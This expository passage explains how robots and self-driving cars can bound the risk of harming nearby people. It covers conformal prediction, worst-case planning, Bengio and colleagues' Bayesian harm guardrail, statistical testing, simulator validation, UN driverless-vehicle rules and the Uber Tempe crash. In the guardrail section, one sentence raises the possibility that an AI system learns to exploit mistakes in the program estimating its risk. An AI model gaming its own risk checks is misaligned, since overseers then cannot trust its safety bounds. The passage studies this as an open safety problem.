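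A designer can instead rank past walks by the largest error in each. Nineteen walks are then enough for a 5% failure rate, but the circle has the same radius at every step, so it is wider than necessary for the near future.

Lindemann and colleagues tested their method in simulation, calibrating it on 2,000 walks by groups of three pedestrians and allowing a failure rate of 5% over 2.5 s. Of 500 new walks, 498 (99.6%) stayed inside the regions throughout, compared with the required 95%. Adding up the failure rates makes the regions wider than necessary, because a walk that falls outside one region often falls outside the next as well.

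They also simulated a car at a junction with four pedestrians, where it came too close to someone in 1 of 100 runs. They take this as confirmation of their theorem, which allows 5. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't test the theorem's guarantee, because the car did not follow the method exactly. With limited data, they calibrated for 15 s of a 30 s drive. They also used the smallest of several calculated radii and let the planner enter the safety margin, with a penalty, when it could find no other plan.

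### What an average guarantee leaves out

The 95% guarantee holds on average over cases, but the robot has to act in a particular one. Suppose 1% of walkers would fall into the hole. A region that contains 95% of all walkers can miss everyone who would fall and still meet its guarantee. This could easily happen, since a predictor trained mostly on people who stop at the edge will have its largest errors on those who don't. A designer could calibrate separately for distracted people, but would then need enough past cases of them.

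The average also covers the luck of the calibration data. With 199 past walks, about nine sets of data in ten give a region whose true coverage is between 92% and 97%. A designer who wants to be confident about one particular robot has to aim lower. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, replace the failure rate *a* in the ranking with

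*a* − √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

where *δ* is the chance of an unlucky set of data. With *n* = 1,000, *a* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, the formula gives 0.061. The robot therefore aims to miss 6.1% of cases, so that it can be 95% sure of missing no more than 10%. With *n* = 199 and *a* = 0.05, the formula gives a negative number, which means that the data are too few for this kind of guarantee.

The circle also doesn't give the probability that the woman will fall. The robot has some reason to leave her alone if the circle around her predicted position doesn't touch the hole, and some reason to bump her if the circle lies entirely inside it. But a circle with a radius of 60 cm is twice as wide as the 60 cm hole in Winfield's experiments, so it never fits inside, and the robot would never have this reason to intervene. Conformal regions are better suited to keeping the robot out of people's way, because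 it then only has to plan a path that avoids the circle.

### When the robot changes the errors

A robot that plans around these regions also changes how people move, so past prediction errors can be a poor guide to future ones. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions do not affect the people whose movements it predicts. They say this is approximately true of a car that drives conservatively, but it is false of a robot that sets off to intercept someone.

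*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* points out that a new robot plan can invalidate prediction regions calibrated on people walking without a robot. The problem persists in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026). Its theory allows for the robot's actions, but its implementation learned from recordings of pedestrians with no robot present.

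*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies a result showing that the loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between the old and new error distributions. If people's reactions move 10% of the probability to larger errors, a 95% region still covers at least 85% of cases. Because the bound depends only on the errors, people can take new routes without reducing coverage if the robot predicts those routes equally well. However, to use the bound, the designer has to know how much the errors will change, and nobody can measure that before the robot starts using its new plan.

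Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose a fix for this. The robot uses one plan many times, calibrates on what people did, and then, before changing the plan, widens the region by an amount that depends on how strongly people can react. If changing the robot's speed by 0.2 m per second can shift a person's path by at most 10 cm, the robot adds 10 cm.

This calculation is circular, because the new plan itself depends on the width of the region. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve it with a constant *κ*, which limits how much a change in the radius can alter people's paths by way of the robot's plan. The new radius must satisfy

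*r*<sub>new</sub> = *q* + *κ* |*r*<sub>new</sub> − *r*<sub>old</sub>|

where *q* is the radius that the latest data support. Suppose the old radius is 2 m, *q* is 0.8 m and *κ* is 0.5. The new radius is then 1.2 m, since 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The robot can't go straight to 0.8 m, because it would drive closer to people and they might react more.

In the main test, a simulated pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, but the predictor ignored this reaction. The repair kept coverage at the 90% target, with the radius settling near 0.78. When calibration was fixed at the start, the radius was about 0.54 and coverage fell to almost zero. The predictor had missed a movement away from the car, so this low coverage doesn't mean that the car nearly always hit the pedestrian. In a second test, with six simulated drones, no method led to a collision, because the other drones had learned to avoid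 collisions.

The repair needs a starting radius that is already safe, a limit on how strongly people react, and many repetitions of each plan (1,000 in the car test). A delivery robot that uses the same pavement every day could collect that much data, but a robot that rarely rescues anyone could not. A sudden fright also violates the assumed limit on reactions, because a small change in the robot's movement can make the woman jump back into the hole.

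Other repairs give weaker guarantees or have less evidence. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also alternates between calibrating and replanning, and gives conditions under which the process converges. In simulations with two and three agents, success rates rose by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. *CoCoNav* (2026) continuously adjusts its regions for a robot in a crowd, widening them after errors. Its guarantee covers the average miss rate over a long run, so a robot with a 5% miss rate over 10,000 forecasts could have all 500 misses in a single afternoon when the crowd panics.

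### Assuming the worst

A robot can ignore past errors if it prepares for everything a person could physically do. The person's reachable set contains every position she could reach by a given time. The simplest version takes only a top speed as input and is a circle that grows as the robot looks further ahead.

| Time ahead | Radius at 1.4 m per second (walking) | Radius at 3 m per second (jogging) |
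|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.7 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 s | 2.8 m | 6 m |
| 4.5 s | 6.3 m | 13.5 m |
| 10 s | 14 m | 30 m |

If the robot stays out of this circle, it can't touch her, whatever she intends. This guarantee is stronger than the conformal one because it covers the individual case. It fails only if she moves faster than the assumed limit, for example by running when the designer allowed only for walking. A higher limit makes this less likely, but doubling it quadruples the area the robot has to avoid.

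This caution quickly becomes unworkable. If the woman is walking down the middle of a corridor 2 m wide, her reachable set spans the whole width after about 0.7 s, so a robot that has to avoid the set can't pass her. In *RACP*, Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024) call this the "frozen robot" problem. They add that a car planning for the worst case brakes early for unlikely dangers far in the future, which makes its passengers uncomfortable and confuses other drivers.

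Several compromises make planning less cautious. Mustafa and colleagues describe fail-safe planners, which follow a plan based on people's most probable movements but always keep an emergency manoeuvre that would cope with every possible movement. Having such a manoeuvre now doesn't ensure there will be one at the next step. Their own planner is a contingency planner, like the one Bouzidi and colleagues tested. While the car drives the first part of the route, which all the plans share, the planner updates its estimate of the other driver's intention. If it commits to one plan before the intention is clear, it can pick the wrong one and cause a crash.

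Worst-case analysis is more practical for the robot's own body, because engineers know its limits far better than they know a person's intentions. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) apply it to a small drone. For each planned position, they calculate a surrounding box that is certain to contain the drone if disturbances such as wind stay within set limits. The drone treats the whole box as space it occupies and uses probabilities only for the person.

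A robust Markov decision process extends this caution to probabilities. Each probability can lie anywhere in a stated range, and the planner picks the action with the best result under the worst probabilities in those ranges. Near the hole, an error bound of 0.18 turns a forecast of 0.25 into a range from 0.07 to 0.43. At 0.43, standing still has an expected harm of 4.3, compared with 4 for a bump, so the robot bumps her. With the same error bound, it will bump her for every forecast above 0.22.

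The robust rule can cause more harm than standing still when the forecast is correct. Suppose the forecast of 0.25 is correct and the robot meets 100 such people. If it stands still every time, 25 of them fall, for a total harm of 250. If it follows the robust rule, it bumps all 100, for a total harm of 400. The rule limits the damage from the worst possible forecast error, but in this case it raises the total harm by 60%.

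A robust planner can become even more overcautious over a sequence of steps, because it usually assumes the worst probability at every step. Suppose a person's chance of falling in any half second is between 0 and 2%. The worst case is then 33% over 10 s, passes the threshold of 0.4 at 13 s, and reaches 91% over a minute. A robot that plans 13 s or more ahead would therefore bump her even if she was standing behind a locked gate and her true chance of falling was zero. Narrower ranges would prevent this, but somebody has to justify them with data or knowledge about the gate.

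### Losing trust in a model

The robot can narrow the range while it watches a person, by checking how well she has followed its model so far. Fisac and colleagues' drone assumes that she is walking towards a known goal. It gives each possible movement *u* a probability proportional to

e<sup>*βQ*(*u*)</sup>

where *Q*(*u*) is higher for movements that take her to the goal more directly. The number *β* controls how closely she is expected to follow the model. At *β* = 0, all her movements are equally likely, and at a high *β* she almost always takes the most direct route. Other researchers read *β* as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of how far to trust the model, since a person who makes a detour may have a good reason that the drone can't see.

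The drone keeps about ten possible values of *β* and updates their weights after every movement with Bayes' rule, which raises the weight of values that made the movement more likely. Suppose there are only two values, and a sidestep has a probability of 2% under the high value and 20% under the low one. If the high value starts with 90% of the weight, one sidestep reduces this to 47% and a second to 8%. The drone's forecast then spreads out, and the drone keeps further away. Old evidence gradually counts for less, so the high value can regain its weight.

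Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. In some walks, people went round a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model of how people move. A drone with adjustable trust in this model almost always kept a safe distance from these people, while drones with fixed high or low trust came closer and took longer. When the model included everything relevant, all three did about equally well. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, adjustable trust saved several seconds but didn't increase the distance. The recorded people couldn't react to the drone, and the model also leaves out such reactions.

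The drone accepts a plan only if the chance of a collision is at most 1%, but it applies this limit to each moment separately. As with Geisslinger's planner, this can understate the risk of the whole plan. Fisac and colleagues say that their shortcut is optimistic, and they rely on frequent replanning to correct it. The risk of a collision during a flight can therefore exceed 1%, even if every probability in the model is right.

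Later versions use better predictors and faster computers. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies the idea to learned predictors that give a bell-shaped spread of possible movements, and widens the spread when trust in the predictions falls. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) simulate 8,192 possible continuations of a person's walk at once on a graphics processor. This takes 0.008 s, which is about 300 times faster than simple code on an ordinary processor and 29 times faster than compiled code.

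Lu and colleagues also tested a real robot, which moved at up to 1.1 m per second among up to five people in a room of 9.6 m by 5.4 m. At first it was too cautious, because the predicted positions filled most of the free space. The researchers therefore assumed that anyone standing still would not suddenly move fast. This let the robot move more freely, but removed the protection against a person who suddenly steps forward.

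Lu and colleagues saw some near misses, which they attribute to inaccurate tracking and mismatches between the model and real behaviour. They also saw people change course because of the robot. The way the robot combines its forecasts may be another weakness. For each spot on the floor, it uses the highest probability that any one person will be there. If five people each have an 8% chance of reaching the same spot, the robot records 8%, although the chance that somebody is there could be as high as 40%. Its planner penalises a spot only from 10% upwards, so this one would get no penalty.

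Online confidence has a more basic limit, which is that it can detect a model's error only after the person has departed from the prediction. The woman walks straight towards the hole, exactly as the model predicts, until she sees it and stops. Each step she takes raises the robot's confidence in the model, so that confidence is highest just before the prediction fails.

Lower trust also doesn't always make the robot more protective. Suppose the high *β* gives her a 90% chance of falling, while the low one gives 15% because it predicts that she will wander in all directions. With 90% of its trust in the high value, the robot forecasts a chance of 0.83 and bumps her. After two sidesteps, the forecast is 0.21 and the robot stands still. Standing still is right if she was turning away from the hole, but she may have stumbled. A wider forecast makes a robot more careful when it is trying to keep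 its distance, but can stop it from attempting a rescue.

### Acting on the most cautious plausible model

Averaging over models can hide a serious danger predicted by a model with little weight. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI system should instead reject an action if its chance of harm is too high under any plausible model. They call the candidate models theories and update their weights with Bayes' rule as data arrive.

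Suppose the robot starts with three equally weighted theories about the woman. After it watches her for a while, the theories have the weights shown in the table.

| Theory | Weight | Chance of a fall if the robot stands still |
|---|---|---|
| She has seen the hole and will stop | 85% | 2% |
| She is about to turn off | 10% | 10% |
| She is reading her phone | 5% | 90% |

The average chance of a fall is about 7%, so a robot that minimises expected harm stands still. Bengio and colleagues decide which theories are plausible by ranking them by weight and keeping each one that has at least a share *α* of the combined weight of itself and everything above it. With *α* = 0.1, the robot keeps the first two theories and drops the one about the phone, which has only 5% of the total weight. The highest chance of a fall under the remaining theories is 10%, so standing still is within a limit of 40%.

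But *α* = 0.1 is too high for a strong guarantee. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory always stays on the list with probability at least 1 − *δ* if *α* is less than *δ* times that theory's starting weight. Each theory here started with a weight of one third, so *α* = 0.1 requires *δ* above 0.3, which gives less than 70% confidence. For 95% confidence, *α* must be below about 0.017. The robot then has to keep the phone theory, so the highest chance of a fall is 90% and standing still fails the test.

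The list grows quickly with the number of theories. With 1,000 equally weighted theories, 95% confidence needs an *α* below 0.00005, so a theory with one part in 20,000 of the weight can block an action. If the data are independent samples from a fixed source, a simpler rule works once there is enough data. The robot finds the theory with the highest product of weight and chance of harm, and uses that theory's chance of harm as the bound. The proof doesn't give the amount of data needed, and observations of a person who reacts to the robot aren't independent samples.

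Both results assume that the true theory is on the original list with a weight above zero. A designer can ensure this for a coin or a simple game, but every listed theory of how a person behaves is a simplification. In that case, with enough independent data, the weight moves to the theories that fit best overall, but a theory that predicts every ordinary step well can still be wrong about the one step into the hole.

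Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a game with ten possible actions, 1,024 theories about their rewards and up to 25 turns. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a low *α*, the system rejected almost every action, so it rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With an *α* near 1, it often caused explosions. With values in between, it did about as well as a system that used the average over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the bound to a plain average.

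The system could stop playing when every action failed the test, but the robot near the hole can't, because standing still is one of the actions being tested. Bengio and colleagues treat harm as something that either happens or doesn't. If a bump counts as harm, the robot may have to reject every action it has. If only a fall counts, it will bump anyone who would fall if any one of the plausible theories were true. A designer can get a more useful answer by taking the lowest and highest chances that the plausible theories give. In the example, these are 2% and 90%, and the threshold lies between them, so the theories don't settle the choice.

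Bengio and colleagues also discuss how the robot learns what counts as harm. Suppose it learns from accident reports. The theories "somebody was hurt" and "somebody filed a report" fit the data equally well as long as people report every accident. When an injury goes unreported, the data favour the wrong theory. Other open problems include the amount of computation required, needless caution, and the possibility that an AI system will learn to exploit mistakes in the program that estimates its risk.

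### Errors that components share

Each of these bounds covers one part of the robot, and a designer has to combine them. The designer can multiply the error rates only if the errors are independent. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss 5% of people. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person 0.25% of the time. But if a pillar hides 4% of people from both sensors, both miss at least those 4%, which is 16 times as many.

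Multiplying the odds from several models leads to the same mistake. Suppose three models each estimate a 10% chance of a collision, or odds of 1 to 9. If the robot starts from even odds and treats the models as independent evidence, it multiplies their odds and gets 1 to 729, a chance of 0.14%, which is well below a limit of 1%. But if the three models were trained on the same recordings and use the same map, the second and third add almost no information, and the chance is still about 10%.

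Multiplying the components' probabilities is valid only if one component's failure doesn't make another's more likely. In a robot this is rarely true, because the components pass information to one another. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) treats separately whether a robot has understood a request, whether its actions will have the intended effects, and whether its internal picture of the world still matches reality. If that picture is wrong, the robot can predict the wrong effect and then use the same picture to check whether the effect occurred.

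A shared error can also make a bound look more reliable than it is. Suppose a robot uses conformal prediction with a tracking system that is misaligned with its map, as in Winfield's laboratory, and places everyone 6 cm too far to the left. The forecasts and the recorded positions are both off by 6 cm, so the measured errors don't include it. The predicted region contains a person's recorded position 95% of the time, but the robot compares that region with a hole whose position comes from the map. More calibration data from the same tracking system would not reveal the mistake.

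Even without evidence that components fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their failure rates, and the chance that all of them fail is no more than the lowest of those rates. The chance that the camera and the scanner both miss a person is therefore at most 5%. To claim with 95% confidence that it is at most 0.25%, the designer would need about 1,200 trials, under conditions like those where the robot will work, in which the two sensors never missed the same person.

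Adding failure rates widens the undecided range. Suppose the robot's picture of the scene has a 5% chance of being seriously wrong, which would make the forecast worthless. The error bound near the hole then rises from 0.18 to 0.23, and the robot can't tell from a forecast between 0.17 and 0.63 whether to bump the woman.

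## Testing an outcome model

The limits on a robot's error depend on numbers that someone has to establish, preferably before the robot is used around the public. Mathematical proof would be stronger evidence than any experiment, but researchers' proofs about ethical robots cover the choice rule and take the outcome model's predictions as given.

### What a formal proof covers

Dennis and colleagues checked the consequence engine in isolation. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the human collides with something, or the robot does. This gives 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. By checking every case with a model checker, they proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will drop the human into the hole only if it predicts the same outcome for every alternative.

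The theorem is about predictions, so it holds even when they are wrong. If the woman near the hole is about to stop but the simulator predicts a fall, the engine bumps her unnecessarily. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator limits the performance of any system built this way.

In Dennis and colleagues' five-by-five grid, one of the two simulated people had a chance of falling of exactly 0.71875, or 23/32, because the only randomness came from coin tosses that decided whether each person moved. Dennis and colleagues also proved that a person never fell if the robot believed that person was in danger and that it had a safe path to reach them. But the robot often had no such path after its early move to the far corner, so the proof held even though one person often fell. The engine evaluated one action at a time, so it couldn't account for the corner leaving it without a good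 option later.

The exact probability also predicted the laboratory results poorly. In the grid, the robot always saved at least one person and saved both 28% of the time. In the laboratory, the e-puck robot saved at least one proxy human in 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how the people in the grid moved.

Bremner and colleagues later verified the decision module of a humanoid NAO robot, which they also tested physically. They converted the module's rules automatically into a form that the model checker could read, because rewriting the program by hand might have changed it. They checked one property for each of Asimov's three laws. With two candidate tasks, the checker examined 1,192 states and took less than a minute per property, but with three tasks, they stopped it after a week.

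Bremner and colleagues made the search manageable by assuming that the robot's comparisons are consistent, so that if task A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The checker then covered 1,708,076 states in 64 to 76 hours per property. Without this assumption, it had found cases where the robot selected no task because three tasks could beat one another in a circle. The assumption seems safe because the robot treats two tasks as tied on a measure only if both meet a fixed standard, which avoids the circles that can arise when close scores count as ties. The supplement gives informal proofs of consistency that rely on basic facts about distance. The team also suggests a monitor to detect violations of the assumption while the robot is running.

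Bremner and colleagues call the three-task check sufficient because the robot's planner adds three tasks when it predicts danger. But in the rescue trials the robot compared five tasks, since the two marked locations were also on its list. The rules compare tasks in pairs, so the result probably extends to five, although the model checker didn't prove that.

In one rescue, the robot misjudged the walking times and reached the proxy from the side instead of waiting in its path. The rescue still worked because the robot replanned frequently. The proof could not have revealed the timing error. Bremner and colleagues say that in an unpredictable world they can show that a robot acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing.

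Recent work extends the rules that researchers can check. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) checks risk-based ethical decisions using Petri nets, which represent a process as tokens moving between places. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a method by Ghosh and Smith that classifies a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and allows for changes in the drone's surroundings. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes adding up a machine's departures from acceptable behaviour over a whole course of action, because earlier engines evaluated only single actions or short plans.

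*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a neural network that predicts risk with symbolic rules for a robot arm. A proof about the rules would hold whatever risk the network predicted, so the network would still need testing.

### What a number of trials can show

A small number of successful trials proves very little. If a robot fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

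*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*.

| Trials, all successful | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| About 3 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A few successful trials show that a design can work, but they give almost no information about how often it fails. A robot that failed 45% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding five times in a row. Bremner and colleagues report one trial per experiment and describe it as representative of several.

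If each trial takes two minutes, 2,995 trials take about 100 hours and three million take more than 11 years without a break. A limit of one in a million can be reasonable because a robot that chooses every half second makes a million choices in less than six days.

These totals assume that the robot never fails during the test. If it fails once, the designer needs about 4,740 trials to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. If the designer then fixes the fault, they must restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different robot. Restarting the count without changing the robot is misleading. A robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure, so it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts.

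The trials also have to be independent. Suppose 100 volunteers each walk towards the hole 30 times. If each volunteer always behaves the same way, the 3,000 trials count as only 100, and the upper limit is 3% instead of 0.1%. Similarly, thousands of trials in one laboratory can all use the same misaligned map.

To test whether a robot can rescue people from falls, the designer needs trials with people who would fall without its help. If only 1% of walkers would fall, it takes about 300,000 walkers to get 2,995 relevant trials. The designer also needs to count separately how often the robot bumps into people needlessly.

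Testing a forecast probability can take far fewer trials if the probability is far from the threshold for acting. In the first section's imagined trial with a safety net, model B gave 40 people a 60% chance of stepping into the hole, and 24 of them did. With 95% confidence, the true rate for such people is between 43% and 75%. Model B gave the other 60 people a 10% chance, and 6 stepped in, so the true rate for them is between 4% and 21%. Both ranges exclude the 40% threshold for a bump, so 100 walkers are enough to support model B's choice for both groups. But if the true rate in the riskier group were 45%, the designer would need about 600 people from that group for an 80% chance of showing that the rate was above 40%.

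### Outcomes that an intervention hides

The designer could count those falls only because the robot watched without acting. If the robot acts on model B, it bumps all 40 people in the riskier group, and nobody can observe how many of them would have fallen. If it acts on model C, it bumps everyone, so the records contain no evidence about who would have fallen.

Training a new model on such records can be dangerous. The records list 40 people who looked likely to fall and didn't. Unless the developer takes the bumps into account, the new model will predict that similar people are safe. The robot will then leave such people alone, and about 24 of the next 40 will fall.

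One remedy is to let the robot forecast without acting and compare its forecasts with what people do. A designer can run this test for months in ordinary places, which also shows how common each behaviour is. It works well for harmless events, such as which way people turn. Near a real hole, however, someone has to protect people who are about to fall, and a guard who pulls them back hides the outcome just as the robot would. The test also can't show what would happen after a bump.

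A harmless replica avoids the first problem and can solve the second. The designer puts a net in the hole and has the robot decide at random whether to carry out each bump. Suppose the robot would normally bump 200 people. It leaves 100 alone, and 60 of them step in. It bumps the other 100, and 12 step in. We can estimate from this that a bump prevents about 80% of falls. The random choice matters because the two groups are then unlikely to differ much in other ways, such as how many people were looking at their phones.

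The robot can withhold one in ten of its bumps at random instead of half. Each person it leaves alone then represents about ten people in the group. The designer has fewer cases to count, but the robot's behaviour stays closer to normal.

A replica's weakness is that people may not treat it as a real danger. Volunteers who know about the net may step in out of curiosity, but hiding it from them means deceiving them about a danger. Winfield's trials used robots in place of people, so they put nobody at risk but couldn't show how a frightened person would react to an approaching robot.

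The designer can also compare people whom the robot bumped with similar people in older recordings whom nobody stopped. This works only if the recordings contain enough of these similar people. A robot that always bumps people above a fixed threshold never produces such recordings itself, so they have to come from another source.

Comparing people the robot bumped with people it didn't can mislead, even if both groups were moving at the same speed and in the same direction. Suppose a supervisor cancels a bump whenever the person has clearly seen the hole, but the records don't include the reason. The people the robot didn't bump were then less likely to fall to begin with. If 10% of that group fell, a developer might conclude that the bumped people also had a 10% chance of falling without the bump, when their true chance was 60%.

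Of these remedies, a randomized trial in a replica gives the best evidence about a bump because it tests both acting and holding back. Watching people at real sites can then show whether the volunteers behaved normally. Older recordings are useful for finding situations to test, but without randomized choices, they shouldn't be the main evidence that a bump is justified.

### Checking the simulator against reality

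A simulator can show both outcomes by running the same scene with and without a bump. But if the robot uses the same simulator for its forecasts, the test only compares the outcome model with itself. Even a separate simulator provides useful evidence only after someone has compared it with reality.

Engineers first need to check that the simulator solves its equations accurately. If it updates the woman's position every half second and she walks at 1.4 m per second, she moves 70 cm between updates, so she can pass over a 60 cm hole without the simulator detecting a fall. Engineers can catch this error by halving the interval between updates and running the simulation again. If the outcome changes, the original interval was too long.

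The next check is whether the simulator's equations describe the real world. An engineer can record a physical test, put its starting positions and the robot's movements into the simulator, and compare the simulated outcome with the recorded one. The comparison should use recordings that the engineer didn't use to adjust the simulator. If the engineer changes the simulated floor's friction until ten simulated stops match ten real ones, those matches are weak evidence that the simulator will predict the next stop correctly.

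Every simulator simplifies something, so engineers can validate it only for particular situations. A simulator that predicts walkers accurately may be wrong about runners, and one that predicts people's paths when the robot stands still may be wrong about what happens when the robot hits them. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a similar requirement in UN Regulation 157. To approve a car that drives itself under set conditions, regulators need evidence that simulated and physical tests agree within the specific area of use.

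### What the UN rules require

Manufacturers of fully driverless vehicles will soon have to provide more evidence of this kind. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted global rules for these vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

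The rules require test environments, including simulators, to meet what UN News (2026) describes as strict credibility criteria. According to Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft that went to the vote requires manufacturers to describe each simulator's scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators, so he has an interest in stressing these duties. But GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also records a proposed amendment from June that would require manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and limitations.

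An earlier UN regulation on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, already includes principles for judging whether a simulator is credible.

The new rules set no minimum accuracy. London says the quality of a simulation must be proportionate to the risk, and he suspects the regulators avoided a fixed threshold because simulators are so hard to compare. According to the UN session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the rules as a whole likewise rely less on tests with a pass mark than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after sale.

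This gives assessors a lot of discretion. Two manufacturers could document position errors of 10 cm and 50 cm, and the rules wouldn't automatically reject either. The size of error needed to change a choice depends on the decision margin, so a single accuracy limit wouldn't solve the problem. It would be more useful to ask manufacturers to show which errors would change the vehicle's action and how often those errors occur. The UN working party was due to review draft guidance on the rules in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), and that guidance could include more detail on what counts as good evidence.

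Monitoring after sale can provide far more cases than laboratory trials. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each met ten people a day would have three million encounters in 300 days. But monitoring would not show what would have happened to people if the robots hadn't stopped them, and it would detect failures only after they had put someone at risk. The UN rules cover road vehicles, so they wouldn't apply to the robot near the hole.

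### Steering tests towards rare dangers

A manufacturer can run millions of simulated tests without including the situations that matter. The UN rules therefore require manufacturers to explain how they select scenarios, including their measures and targets for covering the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes this requirement and adds that results from simulations, test tracks and real roads must together provide enough coverage. This coverage doesn't show how often each situation occurs.

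Suppose 1% of people near the hole are looking at their phones. The robot makes a harmful mistake with 2% of these people and with 0.01% of everyone else, so its overall rate is about 3 mistakes per 10,000 people. If the designer simulated people at random, they would need about 3,300 tests on average to find one mistake.

The designer can instead run 1,000 tests in which half of the simulated people are looking at their phones. About ten of those tests will produce a mistake, so the designer finds the problem quickly. But the raw mistake rate of 1% is more than 30 times too high, because phone users are 50 times as common in the tests as in real life.

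The designer can correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each test by how common its situation is in reality divided by how common it is in the tests. Each test with a phone user gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and every other test gets 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. The estimated mistake rate is the sum of the weights of the tests that went wrong, divided by the total number of tests. Ten mistakes with phone users give an estimate of 0.02%.

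This estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate is likely to be wrong. There is a 95% chance that none of the 500 tests with other people will produce a mistake, in which case the estimate stays at about 0.02%, a third too low. If one does, its weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 0.22%, about seven times the true value.

The designer has therefore learned a lot about phone users but little about everyone else. Even if the robot makes no mistakes in 500 tests with other people, the upper limit on its mistake rate for them is 0.6%, or 20 times its true overall rate. The weights can also be wrong. If 3% of people use their phones near the hole, the harm from that group is three times as high as the designer calculated. No weight can correct for a situation the tests never include, such as a person in a wheelchair.

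Another method breaks a rare event into more likely stages. For example, a fall might require four things: a person is distracted, she walks towards the hole, the robot detects her late, and its bump fails to stop her. If each has a 10% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000. The designer simulates the first stage 1,000 times, starts the next 1,000 runs from cases where it occurred, and repeats this for each later stage. If the runs are roughly independent, these 4,000 runs estimate the chance of a fall with a typical error of about 19%. Ordinary random tests would need about 280,000 runs for the same precision.

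That figure measures only random variation within the simulator. If the simulator gives each stage an 8% chance instead of the true 10%, its estimate for the whole event is 41% of the true rate. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

An algorithm can also search for failures directly by changing the scene a little at a time and keeping the changes that bring the robot closer to a mistake. This is good for finding faults, but the number it finds can't be used as a failure rate, because the search favors unusual cases. Some of the failures may come from faults in the simulator and would never happen to a real robot, so the designer should repeat a sample of the failures in a harmless physical replica. The designer should also repeat some scenes that the simulator rated safe, because checking only the failures would never reveal a danger the simulator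 missed.

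## Acting when the forecast cannot be trusted

However well a designer tests an outcome model, its forecast will sometimes be too uncertain for the robot to decide whether to bump the woman near the hole. The robot needs a fallback action for these cases.

Even a fallback has consequences, so choosing one depends on another forecast. Standing still is right only if the woman will probably stop. Waiting for another measurement helps only if there is time to use it, and handing over to a person works only if that person is paying attention. In two well-documented crashes of self-driving cars, the fallback relied on an assumption that proved false.

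### A car that kept changing its forecast

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes the car's record of the seconds before the impact.

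| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where she is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where she is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where she is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
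| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays where she is, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The labels were perception errors. The system never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

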